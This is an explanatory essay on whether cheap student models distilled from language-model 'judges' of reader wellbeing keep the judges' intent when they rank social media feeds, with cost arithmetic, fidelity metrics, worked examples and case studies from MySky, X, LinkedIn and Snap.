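# Does Distilling Expensive Wellbeing Judgments into Cheap Ranking Models Preserve Their Intent?

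## How a costly judgment becomes a cheap ranking score

A recommender system is software that chooses which of a platform's posts a person sees, and in what order. Most of these systems predict behaviour, such as which posts the person will like, share or linger over. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can instead follow written instructions to score how good or bad seeing a post is likely to be for the reader. A language model used this way is called a *judge*. The *intent* is what the people who wrote its instructions wanted the feed to do for its users.

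Scoring every post in a large feed with the judge would be slow and expensive, so engineers train a much smaller model, the *student*, to reproduce the judge's scores. This procedure is known as distillation. The feed is then ordered by a copy of the judge's scores, which were themselves an attempt to put someone's intent into practice. The student can score posts differently from the judge, which is a failure of *fidelity*, and the judge can be wrong about what is good for people, which is a failure of *validity* that more accurate copying does not fix.

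### From millions of posts to one screen

Large platforms usually build their feeds in three stages, as described in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). Light, fast methods first retrieve a set of candidates from the whole inventory. A heavier model, the *ranker*, then scores each candidate. Finally, the platform adjusts the sorted list, for example to stop one author from filling the screen. Retrieval takes a platform from millions of posts to a few thousand "possibly good" ones, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, a September 2026 post by the researcher Jonathan Stray about a feed of that name. The ranker never scores a post that retrieval drops, so a wellbeing signal used only at the ranking stage cannot bring that post back.

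The ranker's score is usually a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, each fₖ is one predicted signal and wₖ is the weight the platform puts on it. Lazar and colleagues list the typical signals as predicted engagement, predicted answers to quality surveys, and the outputs of classifiers that check posts against platform policy. For example, in the ranking code that X (2026) has published, the signals are probabilities that the user will take particular actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, and following the author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower.

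A wellbeing score enters the ranking formula as one more term, w_W · W(u, i), and its effect depends on the weight w_W. In an invented example, a platform gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 2. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, for a total of 0.30. Post B has chances of 0.10 and 0.02, for a total of 0.14. The judge gives A a wellbeing score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.9. At a wellbeing weight of 0.1, A still ranks first, by 0.32 to 0.23. At a weight of 0.3, B ranks first, by 0.41 to 0.36. If a student model replaces the judge and scores B 0.2 too low, B's total falls to 0.35 and A ranks first again. A modest copying error can therefore undo the term's whole effect when two posts have similar totals, as many do in a list of hundreds of candidates.

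### Why the judge cannot score everything

Using a large model to judge every post directly would cost too much. Suppose, with invented round figures, that a large platform answers 1 billion feed requests a day and ranks 500 candidate posts for each, which makes 500 billion judgments a day. A model priced at 20 cents per million tokens (word fragments) that processes 500 tokens per post would cost about $0.0001 per judgment. The total would be $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year.

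Suppose instead that the same platform receives 100 million new posts a day and has the judge score each of them once. That costs $10,000 a day, which is 5,000 times less for the same model at the same price. So the expense comes mainly from judging each post *for each user*, and scoring every post once is cheap by comparison. This matters because much of what people mean by wellbeing depends on who sees the post.

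There are three ways to save, and a platform can combine them.

- **Judge each item once and store the score.** The judge itself does the work, but W(u, i) shrinks to W(i), the same number for every reader.
- **Distil.** The judge scores a sample, and a student trained on that sample scores everything else. A million judgments for training cost $100 at the invented price. If the student then costs a thousandth as much per item as the judge, scoring all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs comes to $50,000 a day.
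- **Build a cascade.** A cheap model handles most items and passes some on to the judge, a step called *deferral*. If it defers 1% of the pairs, the judge costs $500,000 a day, and a great deal then hangs on which 1% it picks.

Speed matters as well as money, because a feed has to load while somebody waits. Small developers run into both limits. Matt Birchler runs a website that picks out posts from a user's Mastodon and Bluesky feeds. Its iOS app has a feature for finding good posts that got little attention, which Google's Gemini model powered from launch. Birchler (2026), in *Hidden gems comes to Best-o-Masto on the web*, reports that this worked fine but was slow and cost "real money to run", so users had to bring their own paid access to the model. In September 2026 Birchler turned to a new model that is not a language model.

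### Distillation, step by step

Engineers first draw a sample of posts, or of user-post pairs, from the platform's traffic. If they draw at random from *impressions* (single showings of one item to one user), the sample reflects what people mostly see. Content with a *prevalence* of one in 100,000 impressions will appear only about ten times in a sample of a million, which gives a model very little to learn from.

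Next the judge scores every item in the sample under the same instructions, and those scores become the training labels. A *soft* label keeps the degree, such as 0.55 for one post and 0.98 for another, while a *hard* label records only whether the item is good for the user. With a cut-off of 0.5, hard labelling marks both posts "good", which removes the difference between their scores before the student is trained.

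Training then adjusts the student until its outputs lie close to the labels. With p for the judge's score and q for the student's, a common measure of the error on one item is

L = −[ p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q) ]

which is smallest when q equals p. With hard labels, p is always 0 or 1. A student can still recover some gradation from those, because posts near the cut-off resemble one another and receive mixed verdicts. What it recovers is how often the verdicts split, though, which need not match how strongly the judge leaned on any one post.

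Soft labels look plainly better, but only if the judge's numbers deserve copying. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, is doubtful. Language models often hand back hard labels. One can extract the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, or simply ask it how confident it is, but Pospisil sees no reason to expect either number to have good *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often a model is right. Nor will the model know whether the thing it is looking for is rare or common in the population at hand. Pospisil's remedy is to stop treating the verdict as an answer and feed it into a small statistical model:

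p(y = 1 | x) = σ(α + β · LLM(x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits α and β to cases whose true outcome y is known. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches the raw verdict. Fitting to known outcomes is sound advice for spam, where somebody can check y. For wellbeing, y is how the reader fared, and a platform would have to ask people or follow them over time to get it. A team that distils straight from the judge skips that step, so the student inherits any miscalibration the judge had.

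The last two steps are precomputing and serving. The platform runs the student over each new post as it arrives and stores its scores. When a request comes in, the ranker looks up the stored scores, puts them into the weighted sum and sorts the posts by the result.

Scores are easy to store if they depend only on the post. If they also depend on the user, there are far too many user-post pairs to store, and the usual solution is a *two-tower model*. One network, the user tower, turns what the platform knows about a user into an embedding a_u, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A separate network, the item tower, turns each post into a list b_i of the same length. The score is their dot product, a_u · b_i, which is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the invented example, the item tower runs 100 million times a day and the user tower at most 1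 billion times, and each of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairings then needs only a dot product. CTRL-Rec, a research method for steering a feed by written requests, distils a language model's judgments into embeddings in this way.

The design that makes this saving possible also limits what the model can express. The model combines post and user only in that final multiplication, so a post has the same few hundred numbers whoever is reading. A judge given both the post and the reader's history can connect a joke about drinking with the reader's announcement last week that they had quit. A two-tower student can make that connection only if training happened to encode the relevant information in both lists of numbers.

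X's system falls between these extremes. It uses two towers for retrieval, but its ranker processes the user's history and the candidates together. The ranker blocks the candidates from influencing one another, so a post's score for a given user does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. X says it does this to keep scores consistent and let the system reuse them.

### What runs in 2026

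Of the feeds in public use, MySky probably comes closest to having an explicit term for the good of its users. The project is based at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University and runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone supply a feed. Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, put it at over 60,000 daily active users in August. Its settings panel shows all the stages. A screenshot in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows 30% of candidate posts coming from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from what is popular. Below that are the ranking sliders, with "Engaging" and "Constructive" each at 0.50 and "Politics" at its default of 1.0. Penalties for repeated authors and topics come last.

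The engagement score and the constructive score come from different systems. For engagement, AT Protocol describes a standard two-tower model that outputs the probability that a particular user will like, reply or follow. The constructive score rates the post itself on whether it shows reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect, and a real attempt to communicate across differences. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that MySky builds this score on classifiers developed through Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. MySky gives weight to signals such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity, and marks posts down for generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. Angry posts can still score well if the anger helps people relate across a disagreement.

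Perspective's classifiers are designed to be cheap to run. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) describe one generation of its toxicity models, which is compact enough for a public service that must respond quickly. It performed competitively with the winning entries of a 2020 contest in multilingual toxicity detection while using less than a tenth of the memory. Jigsaw once announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. At the invented price of $0.0001 per request, a language-model judge would have cost $50,000 a day.

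Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service stops after December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. If MySky still calls it, the feed needs a substitute within weeks. One possible successor is a language-model scorer, which AT Protocol listed in September as "coming soon". It would score a post's relevance to a prompt, so users could describe the feed they want in their own words. But if each user's prompt is different, posts have to be judged separately for each user, which is expensive. If MySky's 60,000 users each loaded the feed ten times a day, with 500 candidates each time, the scorer would make 300 million judgments a day, costing $30,000 at the invented price. AT Protocol puts the cost of running the entire present system at thousands of dollars a month. So even a small feed has reason to store scores, distil or defer.

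X's system is far larger. X calls its ranker a "Grok-based transformer", after the Grok language models from its sister company xAI. The name can mislead, because the ranker takes only its network design from Grok. xAI had released that design as open source, and X adapted it for recommendation. The ranker predicts engagement from sequences of past engagement, and nobody has instructed it to consider what would be good for the reader. PPC Land (2026) counted 15 predicted actions in the January release, which omitted their numerical weights.

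Since May 15, 2026, X's published code has also included a service named Grox, which runs a Grok model once on each incoming post. X says its tasks include detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing policy. The published scoring formula uses only predicted actions, not Grox's labels, and a separate filter removes spam, violence and gore after ranking. X could add a wellbeing judge by giving Grox another instruction and adding a term to the scoring formula, but its published description includes neither.

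Neither feed optimises wellbeing. X optimises predicted engagement, with deductions for posts that users would probably block, mute or report. MySky optimises an adjustable mix of engagement and constructiveness. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) does come close in its aims, which include a feed "designed for individual and public good". But constructiveness describes how a post addresses other people, and the evidence cited for it concerns how people feel about their political opponents. A feed can make users warmer toward the other party and still leave them regretting the time they spent on it. The evidence comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. It randomly assigned participants to one of five ranking algorithms or a control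 group, and 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week.

### Will falling prices make all this unnecessary?

The compression problem might disappear as model prices keep dropping. Lazar and colleagues came close to saying so in July 2025, when they thought it plausible that within two years consumer devices would run models as capable as the best of that time, which would let individuals have their own recommenders.

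A language model can already score the posts in a small feed directly. *How Joshua's filtered Bluesky feed works* describes one person's feed, which GPT-4o mini scores for about $0.50 to $1.50 a month. According to the page, a cheaper model could probably do the job, but there is no pressure to look for one. Live scoring can also be fast enough to use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension intercepted each batch of posts from X and sent it to a server for scoring and reordering before the page displayed it. At the same price per person, feeds like Joshua's for a hundred million people would cost $50 million to $150 million a month, which the richest platforms could afford.

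The objection has merit. If the price fell a thousandfold, the $50 million a day in the invented example would become $50,000, which would nearly solve the cost problem at the ranking stage. Retrieval would still be too expensive, because matching 1 billion requests against 100 million posts gives 10¹⁷ pairs, and judging them would cost $10 billion a day even at the lower price. A cheaper method therefore has to choose the 500 candidates, and if that method predicts only engagement, the judge can rank only posts that were chosen for their predicted engagement.

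Platforms are also likely to keep upgrading the judge. When last year's model becomes nearly free, a platform that cares about the quality of the judgment will want to use this year's model and give it more context. Including 10,000 tokens of a user's history with each 500-token post means processing 21 times as much text per judgment as the post alone, though a system that reuses its work on the history could avoid some of that. The best available judgment may therefore remain better than the one a platform can afford, even as both improve.

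Cheap language models are often products of distillation themselves. Lazar and colleagues are optimistic partly because firms routinely shrink large models, or train small ones on data that large ones produce, while keeping performance on the tasks they measure. A platform that replaces its own student model with a small language model is therefore often using one that someone else distilled for general use, without particular attention to whether it preserved the larger model's judgments about what is good for a reader.

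## What it would mean for intent to be preserved

Whether a smaller model has "preserved" a judgment depends on what one compares with what. The designers' aim changes form several times before it affects anybody:

aim → written instructions → judge's scores → student's scores → served feed → users' lives

Distillation is the middle step. Even a perfect copy of the judgments cannot restore something the instructions left out, or stop the ranker from giving the result too little weight to matter. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how platforms usually build a value into a feed. They name an outcome as a concept, turn the concept into a metric, and use the metric to adjust recommendations. Distillation adds a step, because platforms then adjust the feed with an estimate of the metric.

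### What can go wrong at each link

A team may want its feed to stop making people miserable about their bodies, but no model can score that aim as it stands. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, borrows two terms from social science to describe the next step. The "background concept" is the broad range of meanings that people attach to a word such as wellbeing, and the "systematized concept" is the explicit definition somebody settles on. That definition leaves out some of the original meanings. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), wellbeing includes health, relationships and a sense of purpose, and it can mean entertainment now or a useful skill later. A rule such as "mark down posts that promote extreme dieting" is sensible, but it misses gym selfies, which can also make people feel bad about their bodies.

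Rules about rare cases are especially easy to lose. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Snap had a language model draft the guideline for judging whether a product suits a user. Their procedure kept a proposed rule only if it improved agreement with human labels on a calibration sample. It repeatedly rejected a rule against age or gender mismatches because such pairs were too rare in the sample to make a measurable difference. The rule was therefore lost before any student model existed, and human editors had to add it as an absolute override.

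The judge then has to apply the instructions as their writers meant them. LinkedIn has documented this step unusually well, though for the relevance of search results and not for wellbeing. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a written policy, a few hundred examples that in-house experts graded from 0 to 4, and a judge built on an OpenAI model. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In people search, the judge's agreement with the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 among the experts themselves.

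Part of the judge's gain came from clearer wording, and part came from correcting the experts' grades after the judge's reasoning turned up evidence they had overlooked. Those corrections are reasonable, but they also bring the experts' grades closer to the judge's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who see a model's answer first tend to go along with it even when it is wrong.

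At the next step, the student can fail to learn a distinction, or learn it only for common cases. LinkedIn distilled twice. The first student, an 8-billion-parameter model, is 92 times cheaper to run than the judge, and agrees with the judge at 0.81 and with the experts at 0.73. A far smaller model, distilled from that student, does the live ranking. Le and colleagues checked it against the student and found agreement of 0.767.

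Good scores can still produce a bad feed. Retrieval may have dropped the best posts, other ranking terms may outweigh the wellbeing term, or something may break. In one LinkedIn incident, the rate of poor matches in the top ten rose by 40% in a week, while the nearest engagement signal, the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, barely changed.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a particular value, without using a student model. GPT-4o scored posts from X for 19 basic human values, such as caring and achievement, and the researchers ranked each participant's own feed by a value that the participant held strongly. Shown this feed beside X's usual one, without labels, participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was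 100% for the preservation of nature and 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity". The experiment shows that people can recognise a value in a ranked feed, but not that the feed made anyone better off.

The last link is also the hardest to observe. Even a good metric is usually a proxy, and it can be less accurate for some people than others. If older users read more slowly, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* supposes in an example, time spent on a post overstates how much they liked it. LinkedIn's headline result was a 0.25% rise in daily active users, which shows that more people came back but is weak evidence about their wellbeing.

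### Four things "preserved" could mean

Platforms can measure the middle link directly by having the judge and the student score the same posts. The judge's score for post i is pᵢ and the student's is qᵢ, both between 0 and 1, and n is the number of posts.

The plainest sense of preservation is agreement on scores. One measure is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

and another is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

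KL = (1/n) Σᵢ [ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)) ]

Squared error and KL divergence are both zero for a perfect copy. The KL divergence equals the training loss L, averaged over the posts, minus a term that depends only on the judge, so training that lowers the loss also lowers the divergence. The divergence penalises misplaced near-certainty more heavily than squared error does. Scoring a post 0.40 when the judge gave it 0.50 adds the same squared error as scoring one 0.01 when the judge gave it 0.11, but the second error adds about eight times as much divergence.

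Perhaps only the order matters, since a feed is a list. Kendall's tau takes every pair of posts and counts those that judge and student put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, for instance, found an average tau of 0.06 between X's own ranking and feeds ranked by the values users chose. Tau gives a swap at position 400 the same weight as a swap at the top of the screen. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives early positions more weight:

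DCG@k = Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ p₍ⱼ₎ / log₂(j + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k in the student's order ÷ DCG@k in the judge's order

Here p₍ⱼ₎ is the judge's score for the post in position j. Le and colleagues use a steeper version for their grades, in which a grade s counts as 2ˢ − 1, so a 4 counts fifteen times as much as a 1.

A user never sees the whole order, though. Some posts appear and the rest do not, so a third sense is agreement on decisions. Let Jₖ be the k posts that would reach the screen under the judge's scores, and Sₖ the k posts that reach it under the student's:

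overlap@k = |Jₖ ∩ Sₖ| / k

loss@k = Σ pᵢ over Jₖ − Σ pᵢ over Sₖ

Overlap treats every substitution alike. The loss is the amount of the judge's score that the user misses because the student chose the posts.

All of these can look fine on average while one group fares badly. The remedy is to take any measure of damage D, calculate it separately for each group g, and keep the worst result:

D_worst = max over g of D_g

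The groups can be kinds of reader, such as teenagers or speakers of a minority language, or kinds of content. Someone has to choose the groups in advance, and damage to any group left off the list will go undetected.

### Six posts and three students

In an invented example, a reader is recovering from an eating disorder, and the screen has room for three posts. Three student models each have one fault. The first halves every score. The second shuffles four middling posts. The third scores posts as the judge does, except that it doesn't account for the harm a post praising fasting could do to this reader.

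| Post | Judge | Halving | Shuffling | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's good news | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A recipe | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Local news | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| A joke | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A holiday photo | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Praise for a long fast | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The measures come out as follows, with natural logarithms for the KL divergence.

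| Measure | Halving | Shuffling | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.204 | 0.003 | 0.095 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| NDCG@3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Overlap@3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Loss@3 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The shuffling student matches the judge's scores by far the most closely but does worst on tau and overlap. The student with the blind spot beats it on both, yet is the only one to put the fasting post on the screen. NDCG and the loss reflect this difference. The shuffling student swaps posts that the judge scored almost equally, so its many disagreements barely affect either measure.

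The student that halves every wellbeing score can still change the feed, because halving the score in a ranker has the same effect as halving its weight. In the earlier example of two posts competing for first place, this is enough to drop the healthier post to second. Doubling the weight fixes the problem, but only if someone notices it. A platform should therefore compare the student's decisions with the teacher's on the final feed, after the ranker adds its other terms.

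If there are 99 more readers for whom the judge would give the fasting post 0.61, the student with the blind spot is exactly right for all of them, because it gives the post 0.61 for everybody. It still loses 0.50 for the original reader, so its average loss is 0.005. If the shuffling student loses 0.08 for each reader, its average loss is sixteen times as large, but its worst loss for any reader is also 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the student with the blind spot.

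Working systems show the same kinds of disagreement. LinkedIn's live ranking model has an NDCG@5 of 0.968 on the student's labels, but its kappa against the student is 0.767. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) trained five language-model scorers whose NDCG@10 differed by no more than 0.010. They then shuffled the order in which each scorer read the same candidates and recorded which documents stayed above a cut-off. Depending on the scorer, the sets retained under different orders overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, a difference that a team comparing the five on ranking quality would have missed.

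Zhang and colleagues at Snap used the same set of a judge's labels to calculate two standard ranking measures for six ways of retrieving products. Mean average precision correlated at 0.94 with how often the retrieved products were what people went on to buy, while NDCG's correlation was 0.55. With only six data points these correlations are rough, but the choice of measure evidently matters even when the labels are identical.

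### Hard cases

When a student departs from the judge and users are better off for it, the departure is sometimes only apparent. A judge may score the same post 0.4 on one run and 0.6 on the next, and a student that always answers 0.5 is closer to the judge's average score than either run is. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that, in a chess-labelling project, a student matched its teacher better than the teacher matched a second sample of its own answers, because the student had dropped the teacher's random variation.

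A student that really departs from the judge may serve the intent better. Suppose the judge mistakes a dialect for aggression, and the student is too simple to learn that error. The student's fidelity scores fall even though it serves the intent better than the judge does. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. All four senses of preservation therefore reward a faithful copy, and a claim that the student improves on the judge needs evidence from another source.

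Such evidence can be weaker than it seems. Snap's student scored 0.869 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 0.860 for its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test labels came from much the same procedure as the training labels, in which Gemini and GPT-5 both graded the pairs and people settled the disagreements. The student had clearly learned that procedure well, but an error shared by Gemini and GPT-5 could appear in both the training and test labels.

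A student can agree with the judge on 99% of posts and still miss every post that encourages self-harm. If 100 posts in a million encourage self-harm, a student that is wrong on 1% of posts makes 10,000 errors, which can easily include all 100. Even at 99.99% agreement, it makes 100 errors, just enough to miss them all. This student will look excellent on any kind of average, and only a worst-group measure that lists self-harm as a group will reveal the failure.

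Listing a group separately does not provide training examples for it. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, kept self-harm as a separate category, but it had few training examples because public data contain so little of it. Averaging may also be the wrong way to express this part of the intent. "Almost never show this" is a limit, and showing a thousand slightly better recipe posts does not make up for breaking it.

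The opposite case is a student that copies a judge's mistake perfectly, which preserves the judgment in all four senses but not the intent behind it. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves for one family of models that a student trained to match a biased teacher can be left with an error that no amount of data removes. The paper's alternative uses the teacher to estimate the student's errors, which requires cases with known outcomes. In the chess project, the student similarly copied its teacher's error rate, with 4.5% of labels contradicting the facts of the game, and a repaired version cut the rate to 0.5%. Wellbeing scores are harder to check than chess labels, which can be compared with the game itself.

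Dietz and colleagues show how misleading a judge's own labels can become. They took 60 systems from a 2024 retrieval competition and reordered each system's results with a language-model judge. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 on NDCG by the judge's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking was 0.84 before the reordering and fell to 0.63 afterward, and to 0.44 among the top 20. The reordering still improved results by human labels, so this judge was worth copying, even though its own labels greatly exaggerated how good the results were.

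### The argument in five premises

The case that distillation preserves intent can now be put as an argument:

1. The judge's scores track what is good for users.
2. The student matches the judge on ordinary content.
3. The match extends to content that is rare, or whose effect depends on who is reading.
4. The match survives when the scores rank a real feed and creators adapt to them.
5. Cascades and audits catch most of what the student still gets wrong.

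Therefore the feed does for its users roughly what the designers wanted.

An experiment could refute the claim about the judge by showing that people whose feeds are ranked by its scores fare no better than a control group. Agreement with human annotators is weaker evidence for the claim. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels were slightly closer to the annotators' consensus than a single annotator's were, with an average error of 0.95 against 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 6. But those labels recorded which values a post expresses, and a post that expresses caring can still leave its reader feeling worse.

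The easiest premise to test is that the two models match on ordinary content. A platform can score a random sample of impressions with both models and check for a substantial loss in the top k. Passing this test is little evidence that the models also match on unusual content.

For rare content, disagreement between the student and the judge that grows as posts become less familiar would indicate that intent is being lost. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found this pattern in other tasks, where students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often diverged on unfamiliar data, and sometimes became more biased than the teachers. Sensitivity to context can be checked more directly by giving both models the same post with two different readers. If the judge's score changes and the student's does not, the student has failed to capture whatever changed the judge's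 score.

Ranking makes the student's errors matter more, because sorting by its scores moves the posts it overrates toward the top. If the judge scored the posts at the top of the live feed well below the student's scores, that would count against the fourth premise, and more so if the gap widened each month as creators learned which posts rank highly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* compares this adaptation to schools teaching to the test once test scores have consequences.

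Cascades fail if the student assigns high confidence to the posts it gets wrong, because the cascade then doesn't defer them. Audits can fail just because they are too small. If a kind of content makes up one in 100,000 impressions, a random audit of 10,000 impressions has about a 90% chance of containing none of it.

The premises hold to a degree, and some can make up for others. Good deferral can compensate for a student that is weak on rare harms, but not for a bad judge, because a cascade sends the doubtful posts to that same judge. A fidelity audit can't show that the judge is wrong about wellbeing either, since it treats the judge's scores as correct. That requires evidence from the users themselves.

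## Whether the expensive judge tracks wellbeing in the first place

A ranking model trained on bad judgments reproduces them. Soboroff (2024) gives search-engine researchers a similar warning in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. When a language model writes the answers that a test treats as correct, that model becomes "a ceiling on performance", because the test counts any improvement on its answers as a mistake.

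Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the judge. Let r_JW be the correlation between the judge's scores and the real effects of posts on readers' wellbeing, and let r_SJ be the correlation between the student's scores and the judge's. The student's own correlation with wellbeing must then lie between the two values of

r_SJ · r_JW ± √[(1 − r_SJ²)(1 − r_JW²)]

Suppose a student copies the judge well, with a correlation of r_SJ = 0.9. If the judge's correlation with wellbeing, r_JW, is 0.8, the student's is between 0.46 and 0.98. If r_JW is only 0.3, the student's is between −0.15 and 0.69, so even a close copy of a weak judge could produce rankings of posts that correlate slightly negatively with wellbeing. The student's correlation is 0.27, the midpoint of that range, if its departures from the judge are uncorrelated with wellbeing. Real values of r_JW are hard to find, partly because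 people mean different things by wellbeing.

### Three things "good for the reader" can mean

A post can improve how someone feels while they look at it or soon afterwards (momentary feeling). It can leave them glad, looking back, that they saw it (satisfaction on reflection). Or it can help their life go better over weeks and months. Researchers often measure this longer-term wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often in the past two weeks a person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life.

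How people feel while reading something often differs from how they judge it afterward. News of an old colleague's death makes a reader sad, but most people would still want to have seen it. An evening of celebrity gossip can be fun throughout and still feel like a waste by bedtime.

Engagement is a poor stand-in for wellbeing. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), Twitter users reported feeling angry or sad when they viewed political tweets recommended by the platform's algorithm, and they did not prefer those tweets. Even a judge that is far from perfect could therefore improve on the signal that most feeds use now.

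A model that reads a post can most plausibly predict how the reader feels in the moment. Much of what causes that feeling is in the text, and researchers can collect labels to check the model against by asking readers how they feel within seconds of reading. Readers' satisfaction on reflection depends more on their plans and regrets. A model could estimate it from a reader's history and some statement of what they want from the feed, but the post alone contains little information about either.

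Predicting longer-term wellbeing from a single post is nearly impossible. The X users studied in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) saw an average of 158 posts a day, or about 2,200 over the two weeks that a WHO-5 answer covers. One post is a tiny part of that, and the feed is a small part of a person's life. A judge can still apply general knowledge about kinds of content, for example that frequent exposure to fasting tips is bad for many people. Its score is then an estimate of the effect of repeated exposure, and the quality of the research behind it limits its accuracy.

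### How well the judge agrees with annotators

Most of the evidence for language-model judges compares their labels with those of human annotators. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. It did slightly better than a single annotator overall, but worse on three of the 19 values (stimulation, hedonism and achievement), by at most 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. A wellbeing judge would need stimulation and hedonism, meaning excitement and pleasure, because they are the two values nearest to momentary enjoyment.

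Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of 78 values in *Alexandria*. They collected 145 values from six earlier frameworks, dropped those that a model could not identify from a single post, and merged those that overlapped. A language model labels each value as absent (0), weakly present (1) or strongly present (2). The team checked 12 values on 30 posts each, with five annotators per post. The model correctly judged whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, and its accuracy on individual values ranged from 68.8% to 100%. Its average error on the three-point scale was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for a single annotator. Its error was highest for "Restraint" (0.75) and lowest for "Biological and Physiological Needs" (0.28).

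A model can do better than a single annotator and still be wrong about most readers. Suppose five people rate a post 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. A model that answers 1 matches the average exactly, while each person's rating differs from the average of the other four by 1.0 on average. Yet the model's answer is right for only one of the five readers. Averaging makes sense if the disagreement is noise, as it may be when people rate whether a post expresses caring. But a judge of how the post affects each person has to predict those differences.

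Kolluri and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding values whose labels depend heavily on the individual, such as "Personal Preferences", and leaving those to ordinary personalization. That was sensible for their system, but it makes the 81.2% weak evidence about the judgments that vary most from reader to reader.

### Predicting what one person will like

A judge can also receive the user's history along with the item. In *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify with films. They gave GPT-5 a list of films a person had rated and asked how interested that person would be in watching another film, on a scale from 0 to 7. The reference answers came from a dataset in which 51 people had each rated their interest in at least 600 films they had not rated before.

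Ranking 14 recommender systems by GPT-5's labels gave an order that closely matched the one from human labels. Kendall's tau was 0.87, which means about 93% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. But when a person had some interest in one film and none in another, GPT-5 scored the first film higher only 56% of the time. It gave both films the same score in 26% of pairs and reversed the order in 18%. It did even worse when the person's interest in the two films was more similar.

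Both results can hold because ranking the systems averages over thousands of judgments, so many individual errors cancel. Tau was 0.56 with ten predictions per person and 0.87 with 100. Errors don't cancel this way in a feed, which has to order particular posts for a particular reader, so the result for pairs of films is the better guide to how a judge would perform there.

Asking the judge for more detail raised its agreement on pairs mostly by breaking ties. When GPT-5 scored separate criteria such as tone, pacing and cast, and the researchers added up the scores, agreement rose to 69%. But among the pairs that GPT-5 did not tie, the share it got right fell from 76% to 72%.

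A longer history did help, but it is expensive to read. Participants had rated 1,425 films on average, and a full profile with all the details of each film came to about 170,000 tokens. At the invented price of 20 cents per million tokens, reading that profile costs 3.4 cents per judgment, 340 times the cost of reading a 500-token post.

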